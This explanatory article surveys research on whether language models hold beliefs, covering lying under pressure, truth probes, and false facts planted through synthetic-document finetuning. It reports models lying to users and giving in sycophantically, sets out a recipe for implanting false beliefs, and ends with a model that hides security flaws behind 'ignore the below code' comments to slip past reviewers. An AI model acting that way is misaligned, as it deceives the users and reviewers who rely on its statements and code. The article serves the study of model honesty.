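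Evidence from inside the models also suggests that yielding and agreeing are different processes. *« Tu as raison »*, an article in the French technology publication Clubic, describes work by four researchers who found separate internal representations for flattery, sycophantic agreement and well-founded agreement, and could strengthen or weaken each without much effect on the other two. If changing a belief and giving in to a user were the same process, one would expect the two kinds of agreement to change together. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that, among eight open models of up to 14 billion parameters, a usable direction for giving way appeared only above a certain size.

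### Comparing what a model says with what it believes

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, try to establish what a model believes before they count any of its statements as a lie. Each of their 1,500 examples centres on a claim with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4 per cent. They test a model on each claim as follows:

1. They put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to say something false. For example, its instructions might ask it to write publicity for an organisation that would prefer a lower figure.
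2. In separate conversations, they ask about the claim three times in neutral terms. If the claim is a matter of yes or no, they add two indirect questions.
3. If the neutral answers agree, they treat them as the model's belief. If not, they record that it has no belief about the claim.
4. They compare the statement under pressure with the belief and count a contradiction as a lie. They record evasive answers separately.

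The method measures honesty separately from accuracy. If the true rate was 11.4 per cent, a model that believes it was 15 per cent and says so under pressure is honest but wrong. A model that believes the correct figure but writes "under 5 per cent" is lying. Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 27 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but not more honest.

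Developers have since reported much better results. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an Anthropic system card, Claude Mythos Preview was honest in 95.4 per cent of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 90.3 per cent. These figures are Anthropic's own, and 1,000 of the examples have been public since 2025, so the training data of later models may include them.

The benchmark's main assumption is that a consistent answer to a neutral question is a belief. Ren and colleagues know that philosophers dispute this, and their definition amounts to a short test of coherence. They found that larger models passed the consistency checks more often, and they take this as support for attributing beliefs to models at all. But a model that had memorised the poverty rate would also pass the checks.

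They also assume that the instance that made the statement had the belief they found in other conversations, though the pressure might have changed it. To reduce this risk, they avoided situations that present supposed new evidence, along with obvious fiction and role-play. They assume that the situation gives the model an intention to deceive, and do not check each reply for one. To check their labels, they removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its statement had been true. Its answers matched the labels 83.6 per cent of the time. This is encouraging, but a model that tends to please might also admit to a lie because the question seemed to expect it.

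One of the benchmark's six types of situation involves no belief from training. As *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) notes, the instructions in these cases supply the facts, so the benchmark includes no neutral questions for them. Each label also depends on a single claim, so a reply could mislead people about something else and still count as honest. In one example, set in a church with rodents, the claim is that the staff know about the rodents. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* compared the labels with those of a rater model that received the whole transcript, and found low agreement. The rater often found lies in transcripts that the benchmark had labelled honest, and when its researchers read such cases themselves, they often agreed with the rater. They consider this less of a problem when the benchmark is used for its original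 purpose, comparing the overall honesty of models.

### Trained resistance and conviction

Developers now train models to resist pressure. Sokol and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that it trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, and Anthropic's report that it trained Claude Opus 4.7 on generated data about users who push back. One might object that this training makes a model stick to a claim without believing it. A spokesperson coached to say that a product is safe may repeat this in every interview and still keep the product out of her own house.

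The thought experiment about people who came into existence fifteen years ago suggests that a commitment's origin does not settle what it does now. Sokol and colleagues accept that a commitment from later training could be as central as one from pre-training. They propose testing how far a model's resistance to pressure extends. Resistance is a superficial constraint if it is limited to the kinds of pressure and the claims that training covered, but it shows genuine persistence if it extends to new kinds of pressure and to claims that nobody trained the model to defend.

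The evidence so far is mixed. In *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026), researchers rewarded models for resisting some forms of pressure and then tested them on others. The training reduced the models' tendency to adopt a user's suggested answer by 15 to 17 percentage points, but it reduced their tendency to give way after an objection by only 0 to 4 points. It did not help against emotional appeals on matters of opinion. Tang and colleagues suspect that what training covers also explains why all four models in their table defended stereotypes less readily than false claims. Developers train models not to endorse stereotypes, but they do not comparably train them to stand by a correct fact through a long argument.

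Huang and colleagues trained each of their six models on 400 examples of conversations in which the model had given way. The share of cases in which GPT-4o mini held firm rose from 60 to 99 per cent, but Llama 3.3 70B barely improved, from 13 to 14 per cent. Instructing GPT-4o mini to maintain correct answers against persuasive arguments, without training it, raised the share to 95 per cent. A one-sentence instruction adds no medical knowledge, so much of the earlier yielding must have come from how the model treated the conversation, and the right answers had been available to it throughout.

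Huang and colleagues' persuasive messages all argued for a wrong answer, so a model trained to reject every correction would get a perfect score. The spokesperson would also do well on such a test. Detecting her would require showing her a genuine safety report or finding out which products she buys.

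## Representations of truth inside the model

Researchers can record every activation in a language model as it processes the words "this product is safe", whereas nobody can look inside the spokesperson's head to learn whether she thinks it is. If the activations differ systematically between statements the model takes to be true and those it takes to be false, a probe could show what the model believes, even when it tells a user something else. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to working out from a brain scan alone whether someone believes a claim she is considering.

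### Building a probe

A researcher builds a truth probe in four steps:

1. She collects statements that she can confidently label as true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country".
2. She runs each statement through the model and records the activations at one layer, at the last word. Chatbot models pass information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activations at "Tripoli" cannot reflect whether the rest of the sentence is true.
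3. She fits a classifier that receives these activations, but never the statement itself, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Fitting pushes the number towards 1 for true statements and towards 0 for false ones.
4. She tests the classifier on a subject that she left out of the fitting.

The simplest classifier is linear. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and treats the total as log-odds:

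logit(*p*) = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*

Here the *a*s are the activations, the *w*s (the weights) and *b* are the numbers that the fitting adjusts, and *p* is the probability that the statement is true. A real layer has thousands of activations, but this example uses two. Suppose the weights are 1.5 and −0.5 and *b* is zero. A statement with activations of 2 and 1 gets 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, which gives a probability of 0.92. One with activations of −1 and 1 gets −2, which gives 0.12. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and researchers call it a truth direction if true statements lie further along it than false ones.

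Azaria and Mitchell published the best-known early probe in 2023. They labelled 6,084 statements on six subjects (animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions). *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes how they used a small neural network instead of a linear classifier and tried it at five layers of two models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b. Each time, they trained it on five subjects and tested it on the sixth. The survey *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) reports an accuracy of 71 per cent for the probe, compared with 53 per cent when the researchers showed the model five examples and asked it whether the statement was true. The model's activations therefore seemed to contain information about truth that was not reflected in its answers.

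### The word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt this probe for a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and it worked well at first. Accuracy on the subject left out of the fitting was between 69 and 97 per cent, although the highest scores came from statements about capitals, which overlapped with the set about cities. They then tested negated statements. The table shows their probes' accuracy on scientific facts such as "The earth orbits the sun" and on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". For the last column, the data used to fit the probes included the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies.

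| Layer (of 60) | Original facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, with some negations in the fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 83% | 41% | 53% |
| 56 | 82% | 37% | 57% |
| 52 | 81% | 37% | 60% |

The probes scored 37 per cent on negated statements, where guessing would give about 50 per cent. Reversing every answer would have raised the score to 63 per cent, so the probes were detecting something that matched truth in plain statements but tended to match the opposite of truth in negated ones. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably not found a representation of truth. They compare them to an image classifier that has learned to tell cows from camels by the grass or sand in the background.

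The choice of layers may explain part of the failure. A commenter on *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, an online version of the paper, objects that all three probed layers are close to the output, and mentions that the best probe for Llama-3.3-70B was at layer 22 of 80. The last layers have to prepare the next token, so a judgement that a model made in earlier layers may be harder to find there.

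*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses a mass-mean probe, which finds a truth direction by subtracting the average activations of false statements from those of true ones. According to Herrmann and Levinstein, the direction for statements that a city is in some country seemed to differ from the direction for statements that it is not. One explanation Marks and Tegmark offered was that models represent truth separately for different types of statement. In a comment on *How well do truth probes generalise*, one of the paper's authors reports that among LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes carried over to new kinds of statement better in the larger models. The author suggests that small models represent mainly surface features of a sentence and that larger ones develop more abstract representations.

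In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger and colleagues offer an explanation that accounts for the strange scores. They propose that two directions matter. One, which can be called *g*, separates true from false in the same way for all statements. The other, *s*, separates them too but reverses when the statement contains a negation:

activations = average + *t* × *g* + *t* × *n* × *s*

Here *t* is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *n* is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. Changing a statement from false to true therefore moves the activations along *g* + *s* if the statement is plain and along *g* − *s* if it is negated.

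Suppose *g* and *s* are at right angles, *g* has length 1 and *s* has length 1.5. A probe fitted only on plain statements will read along *g* + *s*. For a true negated statement, *g* contributes 1 × 1 and *s* contributes −1.5 × 1.5, which add up to −1.25, so the probe classifies the statement as false. By the same calculation it classifies false negated statements as true, so it scores below chance on negated statements. If half of the statements used for fitting are negated, the contributions of *s* cancel out and the probe reads along *g*, which classifies both kinds correctly. The 550 negations that Levinstein and Herrmann added would have been too few for this, because there were more than 16,000 other statements.

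Keller and Eisenmann report that a probe built on this idea reached 94 per cent accuracy at layer 12 of 32 in Llama-3-8B. The failure with negation therefore came mostly from how researchers fitted the early probes, and is not good evidence that models lack a representation of truth. It is still a useful warning, because the early probes had passed the test on new subjects, and nobody would have noticed the fault without trying a new kind of sentence.

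### Searching without labels

Azaria and Mitchell's method needs statements whose truth the researcher already knows, which seriously limits its use for learning what a model believes about an unsettled question. Contrast-Consistent Search, introduced by Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, does not need truth labels. It searches the activations for a feature that assigns opposite truth values to a statement and its negation.

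They turn each question into two texts. For "Are cats mammals?", one text contains the answer "Yes" and the other the answer "No". The activations for the two texts differ in an uninteresting way, because one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To hide this difference, the researchers subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. They then fit a linear probe that gives each text a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No", by minimising the average of this loss over all the questions:

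loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [the smaller of *p*⁺ and *p*⁻]²

The first part, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second, the confidence loss, is small when at least one of them is close to 0. The table shows why the method needs both.

| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
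| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The probe could output 0.5 for everything without the confidence loss, or 0 for everything without the consistency loss. The last two rows also show that the probe's outputs are not credences. If a model has a credence of 0.6 that cats are mammals, the loss is still lower when the probe outputs 0.99. At best, the method reveals which of the two answers the model accepts.

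Burns and colleagues tested their probe, which is fitted without labels, on ten sets of questions, including film reviews, story endings and common-sense reasoning. Across five models it was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer. A probe fitted with labels reached 83.7 per cent. These averages exclude a sixth model, which had been trained on most of the questions. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by placing several wrongly answered questions before each new one. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but the probe's accuracy on that model was 82.1 per cent before and 83.8 per cent after. The model's activations still separated right answers from wrong ones when its output did so less well. Most of the other models were not misled by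 the examples, so this finding comes from one model.

There are two further reasons for caution. The first is that the loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true", so the researchers counted whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy. This means even a useless probe would score at least 50 per cent. The second is that GPT-J, the only model built like today's chatbots, gave the weakest result, at 61.7 per cent.

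When Levinstein and Herrmann applied the method to LLaMA 30b, using simple statements and their negations, the losses were low but accuracy was only 50 to 57 per cent. At the last layer, the probe gave statements without a negation an average probability of 0.97 and negated statements 0.04, although about half of each kind were true. It had learned to detect the word "not", which gives a nearly perfect loss because exactly one statement in each pair contains the word. Subtracting the averages should have prevented this, but did not.

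*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies a more general problem. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, and the search then finds the next most prominent one, which may not be truth. For example, if every film review came with a note that Alice liked or disliked the film, that difference might be whether the answer agreed with Alice. Her opinion would satisfy the rule of negation just as well as the truth does. *Cluster-norm* proposes grouping similar pairs of texts and normalising each group separately, which removes more of the irrelevant differences, though others may remain.

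### Information that the model uses

A probe can be accurate without revealing anything about what a model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are excellent and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they are not the uncle's beliefs, and he buys shares according to his own bad predictions. Similarly, a probe is trained to match the truth, and it can do so by combining information in the activations in a way that the model never does.

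Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation of truth by steering, which means changing the activations along the probe's direction and checking whether the output changes as it would if the model's belief had changed. Marks and Tegmark did this with prompts that asked a model whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" was true or false. They altered the activations that seemed to encode truth so that they encoded falsity, and measured how the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False" changed. If such a change systematically makes the answers worse, the model was probably using the representation. Since pushing any activations far enough will damage the output, a good test also steers along random directions by the same distance. Only steering along the truth direction should turn "True" into "False" and leave the rest of the text fluent.

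A belief does much more than produce "True" or "False" answers. Li and colleagues used a classifier to identify which activations went with truthful answers. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* reports that increasing those activations in a version of LLaMA raised its score on TruthfulQA from about a third to 65 per cent. The test covers open answers to real questions, but it counts evasive answers as truthful, so some of the gain could come from evasion.

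The results in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) are closer to what we would expect of a belief. The study examines when a model takes back an answer it has just given. The model's internal representation tended to mark the answers it kept as correct and the answers it withdrew as incorrect, even where this did not match the facts. When the representation was wrong, the model's behaviour followed it rather than the truth. Steering towards "this answer is correct" made the model withdraw fewer answers, and steering towards "incorrect" made it withdraw many more. Under steering towards "incorrect", the model first produced further information that could serve as a check, such as the birthplace of the person it had named, instead of stopping after the name. It then paid more attention to the answer it had already given. Similarly, if Sydney began to doubt that the beer was in the fridge,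 she would go and look.

Probes can also detect information about truth in places where changing it has little effect. The residual stream is the list of numbers that passes up through the layers for each token, and each layer's attention mechanism consists of many separate units called heads. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* fitted probes to detect when a model would give up a correct answer to please a user. The probes could detect these cases in the residual stream and in other parts of the network, but steering worked best in a small number of heads in the middle layers, so probing alone would not have shown which places mattered most. The direction the researchers found also overlapped little with directions that earlier researchers had identified as "truthful". This supports the suspicion that a model can give way to a user without changing what it represents as true.

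### Uniformity and the four criteria together

Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity criterion requires a single decoding method to work for every subject. If a model stored truth along the same line for cities and animals, but with the true and false ends swapped, they would count this as two methods. In Bürger and colleagues' formula, the direction *s* fails this criterion because its meaning reverses when a statement is negated, while *g* meets it for negation.

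They do not require a single direction at a single layer. Marks and Tegmark found that probes worked better at later layers as statements became more complex. This makes sense if the model has to evaluate "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" before it can evaluate the two joined by "and". A rule that specified which layer to read for each kind of sentence would still be one method of decoding.

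*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) tests language models against all four criteria, using linear probes fitted to the residual stream and to single attention heads.

| Criterion | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether the probes distinguish true statements from false ones | Strong in large models |
| Use | Steering activations along the probes' directions | Reliable changes in the model's later behaviour |
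| Coherence | Calibrated probes, and probes applied across sets of statements | Moderate across models |
| Uniformity | Fitting probes on diverse data | Truth directions that are consistent across subjects |

The results were most encouraging for single attention heads. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) had also found that probes fitted to the outputs of heads consistently did better than probes fitted to a whole layer. A head does a narrower job than a layer, so its output may contain less information that is irrelevant to truth. Mendozza and Søgaard say that their findings fit some standard philosophical accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism, and support the view that language models can have attitudes like belief if one of those accounts is right.

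Steering gives stronger evidence that a model uses a representation of truth when it changes behaviour further removed from questions about truth. For example, a change in what the model recommends taking out in the rain is stronger evidence than a change in whether it says "true".

The moderate result for coherence is harder to interpret because the incoherence could come from the model or the probe. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to "Paris is in France" and 0.3 to "Paris is not in France". The model may represent the two claims inconsistently, or the probe's scores may be exaggerated. Calibrating the probe reduces the risk of exaggeration, so any incoherence that remains is more likely to come from the model.

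The results on negation are a reason to fit probes on diverse data, but doing so can make a probe look uniform across subjects even when the model has no general representation of truth. For example, a model might have one activation that is high for true statements about cities, a second for true statements about numbers and a third for true statements about animals. A probe fitted on all three subjects could add these activations together and classify every statement correctly. Steering along the probe's direction would also affect the model's answers on all three subjects.

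Two tests would expose this. If the researcher fits the probe only on cities and numbers, it will ignore the third activation and do no better than chance on animals. She can also fit a separate probe for each subject and compare their directions. In the imaginary model, the directions would be at right angles. In a model with a general representation of truth, they would be nearly the same, and steering along the direction for cities should also change the model's answers about animals.

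### What else a probe could be reading

A probe that works on every available topic may still be tracking a property other than truth. Levinstein and Herrmann list alternatives, such as being both true and written in the style of Wikipedia. Each of these would make the probe fail on a particular kind of statement, so a researcher can test for them one at a time.

| What the probe may be reading | Why it looks like truth | How to test for it |
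|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the probe learned the task itself | A powerful classifier can learn patterns that the model does not represent | Fit the same classifier to random labels |
| The absence of a negation | Most plain statements in the data follow one pattern | Include true and false negations in equal numbers |
| Familiar wording | Writers repeat truths more often than falsehoods | Reword the statements and keep their meaning |
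| Plausibility | Many false examples are absurd, such as "Alan Turing invented the power loom" | Use surprising truths and likely-sounding falsehoods |
| Common opinion | Most popular beliefs in the data are true | Use popular misconceptions and little-known corrections |
| What the current speaker would say | Most writers assert what is true | Give the model a character with mistaken views |

*Reasoning Theater* (2026) illustrates the test with random labels. A probe predicted the answers to multiple-choice questions from the activations of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with 88 per cent accuracy. An identical probe fitted to random labels reached only 28 per cent, about the rate of guessing among four options, so the successful probe was decoding information that the activations already contained. A linear probe fitted with the same settings reached 32 per cent, so it could extract hardly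 any of that information. When a linear truth probe fails, the model may therefore still represent the truth in a form that the probe cannot detect.

The most damaging evidence comes from *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), which concludes that models' representations of truth depend on superficial resemblance to familiar text. The study altered the wording of true and false statements and applied three probing methods to models from four families. It measured how unusual each statement had become by its perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to each successive word. It also repeated the analysis with counts of how often short sequences of words occur in text, so the result does not depend on the model's own probabilities. The method may exaggerate the problem, because the best layer for each set was chosen using the original statements and then used for the altered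 ones. If unusual wording delays the model's processing, the representation might have formed a few layers later. Still, if a representation of the fact that Paris is in France works only when the sentence has its usual form, it is closer to recognising the sentence than to believing the fact.

Arithmetic offers a cleaner test of whether linear truth directions track truth or familiarity, because "37 × 24 = 888" and "37 × 24 = 898" are both rare in ordinary text, so familiarity is little help in telling them apart. These directions tend to be reliable when a model can recall the fact and unreliable when it has to work out an intermediate result. This could be because they partly reflect familiarity, or because the model has not finished the calculation at the layer the probe reads.

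To test whether a probe measures truth or plausibility, a researcher needs statements that are true but implausible, or plausible but false. For example, France's longest land border is with Brazil, because French Guiana is part of France. If the model has learned this fact, a probe that measures plausibility would score "France's longest land border is with Spain" higher than the true statement, while a probe that measures truth would score it lower. The researcher can check whether the model has learned the fact by asking it about French Guiana in a neutral conversation.

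Most of these tests use isolated sentences, but users talk to models in long conversations. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, placed other sentences before a statement and measured how a probe's output changed. The output should change if those sentences bear on the statement and otherwise stay the same. The probes did respond to context, but irrelevant sentences often affected them too. Steering experiments in the same study suggest that the model uses the truth directions to help carry information from the context into its inferences. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, describe geometrically how context transforms the truth direction itself. A probe fitted on isolated sentences may therefore measure the wrong direction several messages into a conversation.

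A truth probe also has to be given the sentence it judges. To test whether an instance playing Werewolf believes that Jamie is a werewolf, a researcher has to add "Jamie is a werewolf" to the text, and that sentence may itself influence the instance. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses a different kind of probe, which decodes from the activations which proposition the model represents. After the model processes a text about several people, for example, the probe might return LivesIn(Greg, Italy). It first detects names and countries and then works out which name the model has tied to which country. Such a probe could discover beliefs that the researcher had not thought to ask about, though so far it covers only relations for which someone has built a decoder. The model may also be merely considering a decoded proposition, so the test for use is still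 necessary.

Role-play can help test whether a probe reads truth or what the current speaker would say. *When role playing do models believe what they say* uses characters from earlier periods, who would assert things that people then believed but are now known to be false. A probe that reads truth should mark these statements as false even when the model asserts them in character. The experimenters used four interventions of increasing strength to give Llama-3.3-70B fifteen such characters, then read its activations with probes fitted to Marks and Tegmark's data. They report that, among the interventions that involve further training, some made the character's claims more a part of the model than others did. If the activations had simply followed the speaker, they would have followed every character to the same extent.

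## Implanted false facts as a test of depth

A probe fitted to labelled statements may track what is true or what the model takes to be true. On ordinary subjects the two are hard to tell apart, because capable models get most simple facts right. Researchers can separate them by training a model on a falsehood they choose. If the training works, the model's answers on that subject contradict the facts, and the researchers know exactly where. They can then measure belief depth by comparing how the model treats the falsehood with how it treats facts it learned in ordinary training.

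Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* that developers could also use the technique to overwrite a model's knowledge of dangerous subjects with errors, or to implant a falsehood that would lead a model with harmful goals to reveal those goals.

### Three ways to implant a claim

The quickest way to implant a false fact is to state it in the system prompt, the text a developer places before a conversation. Slocum and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 such prompts, each as convincing as possible, and used the one that worked best. They also tried AlphaEdit, which edits the model's weights. Like ROME, it replaces one item in a stored association with another, for example 350°F with 450°F as the best temperature for baking cakes. It changes one short statement at a time, so they had to split each claim and its background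 into many single sentences. If these sentences had too little context, the model could not connect them with one another, and if they had too much, the edit attached the new fact to the wrong words.

In synthetic document finetuning, researchers train the model on thousands of invented documents that treat the claim as true. Wang and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They write a description of a world in which the claim is true. In the world of the cake claim, bakers preheat the oven to 450°F (about 230°C) instead of 350°F (about 175°C) and put frozen butter in the batter.
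2. They summarise the description as a set of key facts.
3. For each key fact, a language model lists types of document that might mention it, such as textbooks and news articles, and plans particular documents of each type.
4. The language model writes several documents for each plan and then revises them, which makes them more consistent with the description.
5. They train the chatbot on about 40,000 of these documents as if they were additional pre-training text.

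Slocum and colleagues add a marker to the start of every document and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these changes, the model brought up the implanted claim in conversations that had little to do with it. Generating the documents for one claim costs about 80 dollars.

They also varied the documents to see which features mattered. Consistency with the description mattered much more than realism, and it made no difference whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. Variety mattered only for some tests. A model trained on 40,000 paraphrases of the description answered direct questions about the claim almost as well as one trained on varied documents, but applied the claim much less in related tasks.

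### Twenty-four falsehoods

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. They sorted the claims into four grades by how much of the model's existing knowledge each contradicts.

| Grade | Example | What the claim contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing the model has learned |
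| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of that event |
| Subtle falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

Under an inverse cube law of gravity, doubling the distance between two bodies would cut the force between them to an eighth, but it actually falls to a quarter. Wang and colleagues also classed the cake claim as egregious, though it contradicts only the instructions in recipes.

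Claims that the model found less plausible beforehand were harder to implant. On most tests, the probability that the model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions before the claim was implanted explained about 60 per cent of the variation in success between claims. The model's own ratings of the claims' plausibility, from 1 to 10, predicted much less, which is another case of a model's direct report being less informative than its choices.

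### Applying the claim

Slocum and colleagues tested generality in three ways without asking the model for the claim itself. They gave it practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or a web page with a recipe. They asked about consequences of the claim, such as what safety rules a commercial bakery needs for hot equipment. They also asked for Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations from several guessed quantities. One example is the bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run.

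The models trained on documents applied the false claims consistently in all three tests, though they used the egregious ones less in practical tasks. The model trained on an inverse cube law of gravity changed its estimate of astronomers' chances of finding planets around other stars. Editing the weights directly mostly failed to make models apply the claims consistently.

However, models that had the claim only in their system prompt did about as well on these tests as models trained on documents. A model that applies a claim it has just read may be following an instruction, so the tests alone cannot distinguish believing a claim from going along with it.

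The tests may also overstate how much the model infers, because the description of the false world can include the claim's implications, and the documents may then state some of them outright. Including implications usefully settles some of the questions Hase and colleagues raised about which other facts an edit should change, such as whether a year would still last as long under a different law of gravity. But if a document mentions that bakery ovens wear out quickly, a model that allows for this in its estimate may be recalling the consequence rather than inferring it.

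A model may also simply mention the claim too readily. In one published example, the implanted claim was that traders unconsciously favour prices related to the Fibonacci numbers. When the researchers asked the model to estimate the tuition income from certain graduate courses, it cited the claim as a reason for the courses' popularity. But the income depended on the fees and the numbers of courses and students, which the claim does not determine. The smart oven is a better test because the model has to choose a temperature to write the code.

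Another test of generality is whether a model's credences in related claims change. One experimenter trained two small Llama models on the cake documents. He or she then used a probe to estimate the probability each model gave to 20 statements that the cake claim makes more likely, and to their negations. The table shows the average probabilities before and after training.

| Statements | 3 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
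|---|---|---|
| The cake claim | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.09 → 0.47 |
| Claims that it makes more likely | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.47 → 0.45 |
| Negations of those claims | 0.40 → 0.34 | 0.40 → 0.35 |

In the smaller model the change spread to neighbouring claims, but in the larger one it stayed mostly with the cake claim. A different implanted falsehood, that the results of sums depend on where you are, did spread in the larger model. The probe is also crude. The probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 1, but even before training the two averages added up to only about 0.88, so some of the apparent failure to spread could come from the probe.

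*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* found a similar pattern in models trained on politically liberal or conservative conversations. The political shift grew weaker as questions moved further from politics, though it still affected a task that tested for gender bias.

### Doubting the claim

Slocum and colleagues tested robustness in four settings. They first asked an open question, such as how hot an oven should be for a cake. Then they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In the third setting, they showed the model a text consistent with the false claim and asked what was wrong with it. In the fourth, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the claim for four turns and pointed out contradictions.

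The warning about false training only slightly reduced how often document-trained models gave the false answer, but it greatly reduced this for models that had the claim in their system prompt. In the debates, document-trained models often defended the claim with details from the description, while prompted models often gave it up. Models easily abandoned egregious claims, whichever method was used.

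Some of the arguments in the debate were poor, which makes surviving it weaker evidence that a belief is deep. One model had learned that Kansas voters narrowly approved a constitutional amendment in 2022, when in fact they rejected it. In the published transcript, Claude argues at length that a margin of 52 to 48 per cent was too small to have such quick legal effects. That margin is hardly any reason to doubt that the amendment passed, so a person who believed it had passed would also have kept that belief.

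Good evidence had much more effect. When Slocum and colleagues made it look as though the model had searched the web and found a full account of the true facts, the implanted beliefs weakened substantially. They then gave the untrained model a search result that supported the falsehood, and for most kinds of claim it moved towards the falsehood about as far as the trained models had moved towards the truth. They conclude that models are very sensitive to authoritative text of any kind. Implanted and ordinary claims are alike in this respect, but the similarity is a weakness in both. A cook should change her mind about baking temperatures after reading a good reference book, but one web page should not persuade anyone that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

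Slocum and colleagues also gave Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, more time to think. They implanted six claims, two from each grade except events after the training data ends. They then asked the model to reason in up to 30 steps, to analyse the question more rigorously, or to think for a simulated working day. In another version, they forced it to use an exact number of tokens. They told the model to look for contradictions and question its own knowledge, but no method consistently reduced its agreement with the claims. In one transcript about baking cakes, the model acknowledges in its reasoning that 350°F is common advice but still settles on 450°F.

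The result is weaker evidence about careful reflection than it might seem, because the models switched sides mid-reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases, whichever side they began on. If a model rarely reverses its first answer, longer reasoning mostly adds support for that answer. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training may not teach models to question what they already hold.

### Pretending to believe

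A model that has learned to pretend might also pass many of these tests. An independent researcher repeated Wang and colleagues' method with a false claim about honey, then told a Llama 3.3 70B that had not been trained on the claim to pretend it was true. On this claim, the pretending model scored 100 per cent on all four of Wang and colleagues' measures: two kinds of multiple-choice question, an open question, and a test in which the model sees the true and false descriptions together and chooses the one more likely to be true.

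Slocum and colleagues ran a similar comparison. Their pretending model did well on direct questions but gave up the claim when told to scrutinise its own reasoning. In the honey experiment, a warning of the same sort made almost no difference to the pretending model. The wording of the instructions may explain why the results differ. A model told both to pretend and to doubt has to choose between the two instructions, so giving up the claim may show only which one it followed.

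A better test gives the model a reason to stop pretending. Slocum and colleagues put models in situations where acting on the false claim would harm someone. The pretending model abandoned subtle false claims, and false claims about events before its training data ends, more often than the document-trained model did. The comparison assumes that a model remains reluctant to cause harm while playing a part, which is not always true. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 has complied with harmful requests while describing the setting as fictional in its reasoning.

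### Using a claim and rejecting it

The document-trained model used the inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that asserted it. Wang and colleagues had already found that Claude 3.5 Haiku solved problems with the false law but rejected it when the test presented it alongside the true one. The cake model, by contrast, kept to 450°F in its reasoning even after weighing the usual advice.

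The model may solve the problems as exercises, much as a physics student answers a question about a frictionless slope without believing that such slopes exist. This doesn't explain the estimate about distant planets, which the model made without being asked to use an unusual law. Alternatively, the model may have two fragments of belief, like Lewis's beliefs about Princeton's streets, and the request for criticism brings out the one it learned in pre-training. Asking the model to find what is false also implies that the text contains an error. To tell how much this contributes, a researcher could ask the same model to find the error in a text that states the true law. If it rejected that text about as often, its criticism of the false law would be weak evidence that it disbelieves that law.

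Wang and colleagues describe a model that acts on a claim it rejects on reflection. They instructed the model to hide security flaws in the code it wrote, and implanted the false claim that human reviewers always skip code after a comment such as "ignore the below code". The model sometimes added such comments to its code. But when it had to choose between true and false descriptions of reviewers, it almost never chose the false one. The model has something like a belief by the criterion of use, but not by the criterion of sincere assertion.

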